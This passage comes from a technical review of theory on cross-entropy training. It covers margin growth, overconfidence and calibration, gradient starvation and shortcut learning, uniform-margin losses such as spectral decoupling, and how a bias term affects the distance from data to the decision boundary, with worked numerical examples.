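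The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. If we replaced the network's probabilities at epoch 4,000 with 0.911 for the predicted class, which matches its accuracy, and split the rest equally among the other nine classes, the loss would be about 0.50. At least 0.68 of the final loss of 1.18 was therefore calibration error in Berta and colleagues' sense, meaning loss that correcting the probabilities could remove.

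Soudry and colleagues conclude that engineers should use the validation error instead of the validation loss to decide when to stop training. That advice suits someone who needs only the predicted class, but anyone who needs the probabilities would have to correct them afterwards, for example by temperature scaling.

### Deep networks

The linear proof does not carry over directly to deep networks, because their layers multiply one another's effects. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. A network with $L$ layers is homogeneous if it uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative signals with zero, and has no bias terms (constants added to the signals). For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind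 multiplies its logits by eight.

The theorem assumes that training has reached a loss low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, the loss goes to zero and the norm of the weights grows without bound, in proportion to $(\log t)^{1/L}$. The norm grows more slowly in deeper networks, but the output margin scales with the norm to the power $L$, so the margin still grows like $\log t$. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With steps of ordinary size, it requires smoother networks.

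This slow growth comes from the fixed step size. When Lyu and Li enlarged the steps as the loss fell, a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reached a training loss below $10^{-800}$ in 9,000 epochs. A loss that small requires output margins above 1,800 on every training image.

The result about the direction of the weights is weaker for deep networks than for linear classifiers. Lyu and Li proved that the weights approach directions that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Every max-margin solution satisfies these conditions, but other solutions can too. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) compares this to finding a point where a function's gradient is zero without showing that the point is a minimum. A deep network may therefore become ever more confident without approaching the largest possible margin.

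Many modern networks are not homogeneous. A ResNet, for example, adds the input of a block of layers to its output, and the two parts scale differently when the weights grow. In 2022 Vardi described the theory of such networks as poorly understood. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, have since proved the same growth rates for a broad class of nearly homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections. They use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which is almost identical to two-class cross-entropy at large margins. Their theorem also applies only later in training, once the loss has fallen below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from being homogeneous.

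*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) removed the part of each gradient that would only scale up confidence, so that training could not lower the loss by scaling alone. It trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels. These networks were as accurate as networks trained with the ordinary gradient, but had a lower test loss and were less overconfident. Since both methods minimised cross-entropy, the result suggests that growth in scale causes some of the overconfidence and is not needed for accuracy.

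### Stopping before the limit

Large logits are not overconfident if the labels really are certain. To prove overconfidence, we need to know the true probabilities, so Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied artificial data for which they are known. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and a fixed weight vector $\mathbf{w}^*$ determines the label probabilities:

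$$\Pr(y \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-y\,\mathbf{x}^\top\mathbf{w}^*)}$$

The classifier is logistic regression, a linear score trained with cross-entropy. Setting its weights to $\mathbf{w}^*$ would reproduce the true probabilities exactly. Wu and colleagues consider the case where the labels stay noisy however much data there is, and where the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. No classifier can then predict every new label, but some weight vector fits all the training labels, as with the ten memorised photographs.

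They define the calibration error of weights $\mathbf{w}$ as the expected squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities:

$$\mathcal{C}(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,p(\mathbf{w};\mathbf{x}) - \Pr(y=1\mid\mathbf{x})\,\bigr|^2$$

Like Chidambaram and Ge, they compare predictions with the true probabilities, which is a stricter test than ECE.

The first main theorem covers early stopping, where training ends as soon as the training loss falls to the level that the true weights, or in harder cases a simplified version of them, would give. In the photograph example, training stops at a loss of about 0.50 instead of continuing towards zero. Just before this point, the learned weights are at most twice as long as the weights used for comparison, so the logits have not yet grown very large. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected loss on new data (the logistic risk) approaches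 its lowest possible value as the number of examples increases. In this model the calibration error is at most half the excess risk, so it also goes to zero.

If training continues, the weights grow without bound while their direction settles, so almost every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. Where the true probability is 0.8, the squared error of the prediction approaches 0.04 if the classifier favours the more likely label and 0.64 if it favours the other. Wu and colleagues prove that the logistic risk goes to infinity and that the calibration error stays above a positive constant. More data does not remove that constant, as long as the number of dimensions grows along with the number of examples. The limiting classifier is also overconfident in the ordinary sense, because its confidence approaches 1 while the noisy labels keep its accuracy lower.

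The stopping rule requires the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so Wu and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for a perfectly tuned stopping time. They also prove that early stopping resembles a penalty on squared weights. If the penalty's strength is $1/t$, where $t$ is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the weight vectors from the two methods differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. This fits Guo and colleagues' observation that stronger weight decay kept lowering ECE.

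Training to the limit can also harm accuracy. For one class of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate that exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant divided by $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving this bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion, whereas early stopping needs far less data.

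In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) found similar harm when some labels are wrong. They studied two classes that form overlapping Gaussian clouds. In one simulation, they flipped 10% of the labels and trained on 972 examples with 3,888 dimensions. The error on new data first fell and then rose as the classifier approached a perfect fit to the training data. For a range of such problems, they prove that if training stops when the weights reach four times the length of the optimal ones, the error rate falls with more data as fast as any method can achieve.

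In the CIFAR-10 run above, by contrast, the validation error was lowest at the end of training. Label noise is a likely reason for the difference. Most CIFAR-10 photographs clearly show one of the ten classes, so a network can fit their labels without memorising many wrong ones. The validation loss still rose, so overtraining can make the predicted probabilities worse without reducing accuracy.

### Overconfidence without memorisation

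Confidence grows without limit only when the training data are separable, but a classifier can be overconfident even when they are not. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) study logistic regression with many more examples than weights, again on data for which the model has the right form. The classifier cannot fit all the labels, and its training loss has a minimum at finite weights. They prove that it is still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5. With $d$ weights and $n$ examples, the gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to $d/n$ when that ratio is small, so doubling the data roughly halves the gap.

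The gap arises because the classifier fits some of the noise in its training labels, which tilts the learned weights away from the true ones. Take all inputs to which the classifier gives the score $s$. Their true scores vary, with the distribution

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{w}_\star\|\cos\theta}{\|\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|}\,s + \|\mathbf{w}_\star\|\sin\theta\; Z$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_\star$ are the learned and true weights, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The factor in front of $s$ is below 1, so the true scores are on average closer to zero than the learned score. They are also spread out, and because the logistic curve flattens as the score rises above zero, the spread lowers the average probability a little more. If the factor were 0.9 and the spread 0.3, inputs with a confidence of 0.80 would have an accuracy of about 0.77.

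Bai and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples, and found overconfidence at every sample size. A linear classifier they trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes was also overconfident. To check whether this happened because a linear model is wrong for photographs, they drew new labels at random from the fitted model's own probabilities and trained again. The overconfidence was more severe, even though the model now had exactly the right form for the data.

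Overconfidence also depends on the shape of the logistic curve. Bai and colleagues prove that any symmetric curve that flattens throughout its upper half produces overconfidence when training uses the matching loss. A curve they constructed to steepen just above 0.5 produced underconfidence, but only at confidences between about 0.50 and 0.51. All these results are for training without a penalty on the weights. Adding one would usually reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy.

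Cross-entropy training can therefore cause overconfidence even without memorisation. The gap that Bai and colleagues describe stops growing once training reaches the minimum of the loss, but on separable data the loss has no minimum to reach, so confidence keeps growing.

### High confidence far from the training data

A ReLU network can also be extremely confident about inputs that look nothing like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trace this to the architecture. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there. The gaps between the logits then grow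 linearly with $\alpha$, and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose the gap between two classes' logits is $0.01\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the confidence is 0.5025, and at $\alpha = 1{,}000$ it is 0.99995. With a temperature of 10, the confidence still reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10{,}000$, so temperature scaling cannot solve the problem. The theorem holds for almost every input, provided that no two classes have logits with the same slopes in any region. It does not depend on the loss, so it also applies to networks trained without cross-entropy.

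Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from the distances between the input and the training examples. Each example's influence fades with distance, so far from the data all the logits approach zero and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$, even when the network is trained with cross-entropy.

To test the theorem, they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until ordinary ReLU networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But when they brought the enlarged noise back into the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the noise images.

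They also trained networks to be uncertain about noise by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on them. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the level of random guessing. The test error stayed at 8.87%, and the average confidence on test images fell only from 0.949 to 0.946, so the network was still about 3.5 percentage points overconfident on ordinary photographs.

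## Proofs about which features training favours

Cross-entropy training makes the output margins of separable data grow without limit, and it moves a linear classifier towards the max-margin solution. Two theories use these facts to explain why a network may rely on a shortcut when a stable feature would be enough. The theory of gradient starvation attributes this reliance to the gradient shrinking as the margins grow, while Puli and colleagues attribute it to the max-margin solution.

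### How one feature can starve another

Take a two-class linear classifier with the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ describes the background of a bird photograph and $x_2$ the bird's body. For one photograph with output margin $m$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the second weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -\frac{y\,x_2}{1+e^{m}}$$

At a margin of 0, the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.5. If the classifier learns the background quickly and the background alone raises the margin to 6, the factor drops to 0.0025. The bird's body is as clear in the photograph as before, but its effect on $w_2$ is about 200 times smaller.

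Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Every example of one class contains feature 1, a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain feature 2, and the other class contains neither. Let $a$ and $b$ be what the two features add to the score. With the output weight fixed at 1 for simplicity, they grow as

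$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{1+e^{a+b}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{a}}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{1+e^{a+b}}$$

The contribution of feature 1 appears in the denominator for feature 2, so learning feature 1 slows the learning of feature 2. Suppose feature 2 occurs in a tenth of the examples of the class, and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on every example of that class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the network's confidence on an input containing only feature 2 is then at most 72%, even though feature 2 never occurs in the other class.

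Most of this shortfall comes from rarity. If the gradient never shrank, $b$ would grow a tenth as fast as $a$, and the confidence would still be 72%. Solving the simplified equations gives about 66%, so the shrinking gradient accounts for only about six percentage points. With $\lambda = 1$ the equations are symmetric and the two features grow together, so starvation requires one feature to have a head start. The proof also assumes separable data and initial weights for which each hidden unit responds to only one class.

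### A definition of features and starvation

*Gradient Starvation* gives a more general treatment, for networks so wide that their weights barely move during training. The score is then almost a linear function of the weights. Let $\boldsymbol\theta$ be the change in the weights since the start, $\boldsymbol\Phi$ the matrix of derivatives of each example's score with respect to each weight, and $\mathbf{Y}$ a diagonal matrix of the labels. The features come from a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions:

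$$\mathbf{Y}\boldsymbol\Phi = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^\top, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^\top\boldsymbol\theta$$

Column $j$ of $\mathbf{V}$ is feature $j$, the entry $s_j$ of $\mathbf{S}$ is its strength, and the entry $u_{ij}$ of $\mathbf{U}$ is its weight in example $i$. The network's response to feature $j$ is $z_j$, and the output margins are $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{z}$.

Training minimises cross-entropy plus weight decay, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\boldsymbol\theta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the response to feature 2 at the minimum, that is, if $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2) < 0$. Theorem 2 of the paper proves that this happens in a linearised network with two classes and two features when $s_1 > s_2$ and the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are

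$$\mathbf{u}_1 = (c,\; \delta), \qquad \mathbf{u}_2 = (-\delta,\; c), \qquad c^2 + \delta^2 = 1$$

Here $\delta$ is a small positive number that measures how strongly the features are coupled, and $c$ is positive and close to 1. The proof keeps only terms of first order in $\delta$.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with two examples and a larger coupling, $\delta = 0.6$. Feature 1 has weights 0.8 and 0.6 in the two examples, and feature 2 has weights −0.6 and 0.8. The table gives the responses at the minimum, calculated for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $s_2 = 2$. The last row is for spectral decoupling, a penalty on the squared scores, in place of weight decay.

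| Penalty | Strength of feature 1 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 | Ratio of feature 2 to feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2 | 3.71 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Weight decay | 6 | 6.23 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Spectral decoupling | 2 or 6 | 2.29 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Under weight decay, tripling the strength of feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2 by about a third.

The theorem covers fewer cases than the story about birds and backgrounds suggests. When the matrix $\mathbf{U}$ is close to the identity, each feature belongs almost entirely to its own example. The columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are also orthogonal, so if one feature has a positive weight in every example, any other feature must have negative weights in some of the examples where it occurs. A background and a body that both match the label in every photograph therefore cannot be two separate features in this sense,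 and the decomposition would mix them.

### How spectral decoupling removes the coupling

Let $\alpha_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on example $i$, which is also the size of that example's gradient. At the minimum with weight decay, the vector of output margins satisfies

$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}^2\mathbf{U}^\top\boldsymbol\alpha$$

The off-diagonal entries of $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}^2\mathbf{U}^\top$ tie each example's margin to the gradients of the others. Spectral decoupling changes the loss to

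$$L = \sum_i \log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i m_i^2$$

The factor $\mathbf{S}^2$ then cancels, leaving $m_i = \alpha_i/\lambda$ for each example separately. This derivation does not require a small $\delta$ or exactly two features, but the network must be flexible enough to give the training examples any combination of scores.

Pezeshki and colleagues explain the intuition with a single example halfway through training. The network can lower the loss on it by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. The first option also raises the margins of other examples that contain the old feature, and the penalty discourages this.

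The equation $m_i = \alpha_i/\lambda$ is the same for every example, so all the margins end up equal. Puli and colleagues later made equal margins central to their own explanation.

### When the stable feature is perfect

In many image tasks, such as Waterbirds, the stable feature alone determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why linear classifiers still use shortcuts in such tasks. They considered only tasks in which a flat boundary in the stable features separates the classes perfectly, the shortcut takes two values, and the shortcut is independent of the stable features within each class.

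In their simplest example, the stable feature equals the label $y$, and the shortcut equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The data lie only at the four corners of a square. The max-margin solution depends on where these points are, not on how many examples are at each, so it gives the shortcut a weight of zero for any $p$ below 1.

Gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. With the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins, the weights have an exact solution when they start at zero:

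$$w_{\text{stable}} \pm w_{\text{shortcut}} = \log(1 + 2p_\pm t), \qquad p_+ = p,\quad p_- = 1-p$$

The shortcut's weight approaches $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and stays there. Its relative influence falls only because the stable weight keeps growing. For $p = 0.9$:

| Training time $t$ | Stable weight | Shortcut weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
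| 100,000,000 | 17.9 | 1.10 | 0.06 |

Early in training all examples have similar gradients, so the majority sets the direction. Later the gradients could correct this, but by then they are small. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio shrinks like $1/\log t$ in all of their tasks where the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, and that it shrinks more slowly for stronger shortcuts.

They tested this mechanism on neural networks by duplicating examples. A control dataset contained every image twice, once with the shortcut agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it cannot change the max-margin solution. Networks trained on the duplicated data nevertheless depended more on the shortcut, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

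In other datasets the max-margin solution itself uses the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more images by a margin of at least 1, using stable features alone, takes longer weight vectors. They suspect that larger samples contain more difficult images, but they treat the pattern as an observation and do not explain it. A classifier can therefore save length by using the shortcut for the majority and the stable features for the exceptions. Let $r$ be the length needed for the exceptions alone divided by the length needed for all the examples. For a shortcut with values ±1, they prove that

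$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{shortcut}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r = 0.04$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify a majority example whose margin was 1. If $r = 0.95$, the shortcut's weight is at most about 0.05.

### Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions

Puli and colleagues object that a positive shortcut weight need not cause errors. In one of their simulations, a linear classifier gave the shortcut some weight and classified every test example correctly. They wanted to find when the shortcut outweighs the stable feature.

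In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The input is

$$\mathbf{x} = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \boldsymbol\delta\,], \qquad \boldsymbol\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \mathbf{I})$$

The second coordinate is a perfect stable feature. The factor $B > 1$ makes the shortcut larger, so the model learns it faster. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise, which carries no information about the label but differs from one example to the next.

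They trained a linear classifier with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. They reversed the shortcut in the test data by setting $\rho = 0.1$. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data and a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% after 50,000 epochs. A classifier that used only the stable feature would have reached 100%. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the exceptions. The classifier had used noise to fit the exceptions in the training data, which does not help it classify new exceptions.

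Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the max-margin solution behaves like this. Let $k$ be the number of exceptions among $n$ training examples. If $n$ is large enough and

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the shortcut's contribution to the score exceeds the stable feature's: $Bw_z > w_y$. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%.

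The proof compares the lengths of the weight vectors that give every example a margin of at least 1. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with 10 exceptions, 10,000 noise dimensions and $B = 10$. Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1, for a squared length of 1. Using the shortcut requires a weight of 0.1, which contributes 0.01 to the squared length but leaves the exceptions with a margin of −1. Adding a small multiple of an exception's own noise vector to the weights raises its margin from −1 to 1. Each correction adds 4/10,000 to the squared length, or 0.004 for all ten. The total is about 0.014, or closer to 0.02 after allowing for chance overlaps between noise vectors.

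This works because the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular when the dimension $d$ is large. Adding an exception's noise to the weights raises that example's margin in proportion to $d$, but shifts the other examples' margins only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

Puli and colleagues stress that the result does not need more dimensions than examples. The theorem supports this only when exceptions are extremely rare, because the constant $C_1$ in the proof exceeds 5 million. Constants in such proofs are often far from the best possible, but the theorem as stated does not cover the simulation, where about 100 of the 1,000 examples were exceptions.

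The max-margin solution may not explain the simulation. For Gaussian noise, Gordon's inequality (a standard tool of high-dimensional probability) gives a good approximation to that solution. At the sizes used in the simulation, the stable feature contributes about 0.99 to each score and the shortcut about 0.1, and the classifier would get almost every test example right. The trained classifier must therefore have been far from the max-margin solution. One possible reason is the slow convergence that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, and another is that the optimiser was converging to a different solution. The simulation shows that cross-entropy training can fail despite a perfect stable feature, but it does not show that a preference for large margins caused the failure.

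### Uniform margins

In this model, a classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same output margin, while one that uses the shortcut gives the exceptions smaller margins unless it uses noise to make up the difference. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for uniform margins. Their Theorem 2 states that if $d < n$, then with probability 1, a linear classifier with the same positive margin on every training example depends only on the stable feature.

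Equal margins impose $n$ equations on only $d$ weights, and with random noise vectors these equations can almost never all hold unless the noise weights are zero. Once those weights are zero, the margins of the exceptions differ from the others by $2Bw_z$, so the shortcut's weight $w_z$ must be zero too.

The paper tests four losses that encourage uniform margins, which it calls margin control. Each reaches its minimum at a finite margin and rises beyond it. One follows cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and then rises as its mirror image. Another is spectral decoupling, which gave 100% test accuracy in the simulation with 300 dimensions. The loss on each example is lowest at the same margin, and the stable feature alone can give every example that margin, so no other classifier has a lower total loss.

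This guarantee no longer holds when there are more dimensions than examples, because many classifiers then have uniform margins. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with 100 exceptions, $B = 10$ and 10,000 dimensions. Among the linear classifiers that give every example a margin of 1, the one with the shortest weight vector gets about 0.70 from the shortcut and 0.04 from the stable feature, with noise making up the rest. Gradient descent on the spectral decoupling loss, starting from zero weights, would find a classifier whose weights point in the same direction, so equal margins would not prevent shortcut learning in this case.

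Puli and colleagues acknowledge that uniform-margin solutions are not unique in such cases, and rely on experiments instead. In one experiment, the inputs had only 100 dimensions, but the two-layer network had many more weights than its 3,000 training examples. Test accuracy was below 40% with cross-entropy and 100% with margin control.

### Testing the theories against each other

Puli and colleagues point out that their model violates the starvation theorem's assumption that $\mathbf{U}$ is close to the identity. This assumption requires the input vectors of different examples to be nearly perpendicular. In their model, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have a dot product of $B^2 + 1 = 101$, plus a noise term that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Spectral decoupling still works in this model, so the starvation theorem cannot explain its success there.

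The derivation of spectral decoupling does not need that assumption, but it does not fit the simulation either. With 1,000 examples and 300 weights, the classifier cannot give the examples every possible combination of scores, and the terms that couple the examples do not fully cancel. Uniform margins explain the result in this model. The two accounts agree about what the penalty does in a sufficiently flexible network, because the decoupled equations also make the margins equal.

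Gradient starvation also has difficulty accounting for exceptions. Suppose a classifier has learned the background so well that 95 photographs each have a margin of 6 and five exceptions each have a margin of −6. The 95 photographs contribute gradients with a total size of 0.23, and the five exceptions contribute 4.99, about 21 times as much. As the majority's gradients shrink, those photographs contribute less to learning the stable feature, but the exceptions come to dominate training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this shift can help a capable model overcome its bias towards the simple feature.

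Whether a classifier learns the stable feature from the exceptions depends on whether it can memorise them. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, using a model adapted from Puli and colleagues. Without noise coordinates, a linear classifier first learned the shortcut, then learned the stable feature to fit the exceptions, and became accurate on new exceptions. With noise coordinates, it memorised the exceptions and kept using the shortcut. They also prove that, for large samples and vanishing weight decay, test predictions follow the stable feature if there is no noise and the shortcut if there is enough noise.

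Real networks show a similar pattern. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons strongly affects training accuracy on minority examples but has little effect on the majority. Accuracy on new minority examples is poor.

A shortcut can suppress learning of a stable signal even without memorisation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network trained with cross-entropy on fresh examples at every step, so no example repeats. The stable signal is whether two coordinates have the same sign, which neither coordinate reveals alone. The paper proves that when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the shortcut suppresses learning of the signal, even with enough data to learn the signal if the shortcut were absent. Unlike the analysis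 in *Gradient Starvation*, the proof does not assume a linearised network.

The shrinking gradient can therefore be enough to leave a harder feature unlearned when the shortcut has no or almost no exceptions. When exceptions are common, as in Waterbirds, the shrinking gradient alone is a weaker explanation, and the model's ability to memorise the exceptions matters more.

### Confidence or the margin objective

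None of these results requires the classifier to be overconfident, or even to report a confidence. A hard-margin support vector machine computes the max-margin solution directly and outputs only a class, so Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues applies to it without change. The theorem's result comes from the preference for short weights with large margins. Cross-entropy matters because gradient descent on it leads to the max-margin solution, as it does for any loss with an exponential tail. The theorem does not cover losses whose tails shrink more slowly.

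Starvation does not require high confidence either. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that the hinge loss has a full-size gradient until the margin reaches 1 and no gradient after that. Once the background has brought an example to a margin of 1, that example no longer affects the weight for the bird's body. Under cross-entropy, it would still have about half the effect it had at a margin of 0.

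Squared error, which penalises scores above the target as well as below it, can also lead to reliance on a shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse a linear classifier trained with squared error on Gaussian clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that follow the shortcut. If the cluster means are perpendicular and have length 1, the weight on the direction of a cluster that contains a share $\pi$ of the data has size

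$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two large clusters each hold 47.5% of the data and two small ones 2.5%. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, which gives an accuracy of about 84% on the large clusters and 54% on the small ones. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are nearly equal. Lim and colleagues also show that the shortcut can keep its influence when training controls the margins, and conclude that the max-margin preference is not the only major cause.

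This is consistent with the theorem on uniform margins. Puli and colleagues' stable feature has the same value in every example of a class, whereas the clusters here are spread out, so no linear classifier can give all the examples equal margins. The classifier that relies on the large clusters also has the lowest expected squared error of any linear classifier, so its behaviour does not depend on which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

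Lowering confidence during training can still change which features a classifier uses, but the effect depends on the method. Spectral decoupling and weight decay both stop the logits from growing without limit. In a version of the simulation with 800 dimensions, Puli and colleagues found that a very small amount of weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger amounts lowered it below the accuracy reached without weight decay. With $B = 10$, the shortcut can produce a given margin with smaller weights, so a stricter limit on weight length favours the shortcut. Spectral decoupling penalises the score itself, so the penalty for a large margin is the same whichever feature produces it.

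## Proofs about the distance from data to the decision boundary

In the simplest case, a linear classifier without a bias (a constant added to the score), the max-margin solution is also the decision boundary furthest from the nearest training example. This is because the distance from an input to the boundary equals the output margin divided by the length of the weight vector.

In a linear classifier with a bias, maximising the margin may not maximise the distance from the data to the decision boundary. Gradient descent treats the bias as another weight, so the bias counts towards the length of the weight vector, which margin maximisation keeps short, even though the bias does not affect how steeply the score changes with the input. In a neural network, this length includes the weights of every layer. Vardi calls this maximising the margin in parameter space, and it does not guarantee a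 large distance between the data and the boundary in input space.

### A linear classifier with a bias

The training points (1, 11), with label +1, and (1, 9), with label −1, are 2 apart, so the best boundary is the horizontal line halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each.

Cross-entropy training instead approaches the direction of the shortest vector $(w_1, w_2, b)$, bias included, that gives both points an output margin of at least 1:

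$$\min\; w_1^2 + w_2^2 + b^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1 + 11w_2 + b \ge 1,\quad w_1 + 9w_2 + b \le -1$$

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives $w_2 \ge 1$. At $w_2 = 1$, both conditions hold only if $w_1 + b = -10$. The best boundary has $w_1 = 0$ and $b = -10$, which adds 100 to the squared length, whereas $w_1 = b = -5$ adds only 50.

| Boundary | Weights | Bias | Squared length with bias | Distance to each point |
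|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (0, 1) | −10 | 101 | 1 |
| Limit of cross-entropy training | (−5, 1) | −5 | 51 | 1/√26 ≈ 0.196 |

The first coordinate equals 1 at both points, so its weight can act as a second bias. But this weight also tilts the boundary, so raising the first coordinate of (1, 11) by slightly more than 0.2 changes the prediction, even though that coordinate never varied in the training data.

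Theorem 1 of Nar and colleagues generalises this. Suppose that the data are separable and that there are perpendicular unit vectors $r_k$ along which every training point has the same coordinate $\Delta_k$. Let $\gamma$ be the distance from the best boundary to the nearest training point. Let $B$ be the learned bias, after rescaling the classifier so that the smallest difference between a positive and a negative example's score is 2. Then the learned boundary's distance from the nearest training point is at most

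$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

In the example, $r_1 = (1, 0)$, $\Delta_1 = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $B = -5$, and the bound gives exactly $1/\sqrt{26}$. The proof uses the fact that the learned weight vector is a weighted sum of positive examples minus a weighted sum of negative ones, and the bias is the sum of the positive examples' coefficients minus the sum of the negative examples' coefficients. Since all the points have the same coordinate $\Delta_k$ along $r_k$, the weight vector has the component $B\Delta_k$ in that direction. This component makes the score steeper without helping to separate the classes.

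### How far the theorem reaches

Subtracting the mean, (1, 10), from both points moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shortest solution then has weights (0, 1) and a bias of 0, and the distance is 1 again. In general, centring the data, a routine step before training, makes every $\Delta_k$ zero, so the bound rises to $\gamma$ and no longer implies any loss of distance. A larger step size for the bias would also increase the distance. If it were 100 times the step size for the weights, the distance in the example would be about 0.995.

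Nar and colleagues argue that the margin is likely to be poorer when the data span fewer dimensions, because the sum then has more terms. But if the $r_k$ include every direction in which the data do not vary, the sum is the squared distance from the origin to the subspace that contains the data. If that subspace passes through the origin, having fewer dimensions does not make the margin poorer in this theorem.

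This weakens the application to neural networks, where the theorem concerns the outputs of the second-to-last layer. Nar and colleagues prove that these outputs have rank at most one if the layer is linear and its weights start at zero. Outputs of rank one lie on a line through the origin, so every $\Delta_k$ is zero. In a ReLU network they trained on a two-class CIFAR-10 task, the outputs had rank 2. These outputs could lie on a line that misses the origin, but outputs of rank 2 don't have to.

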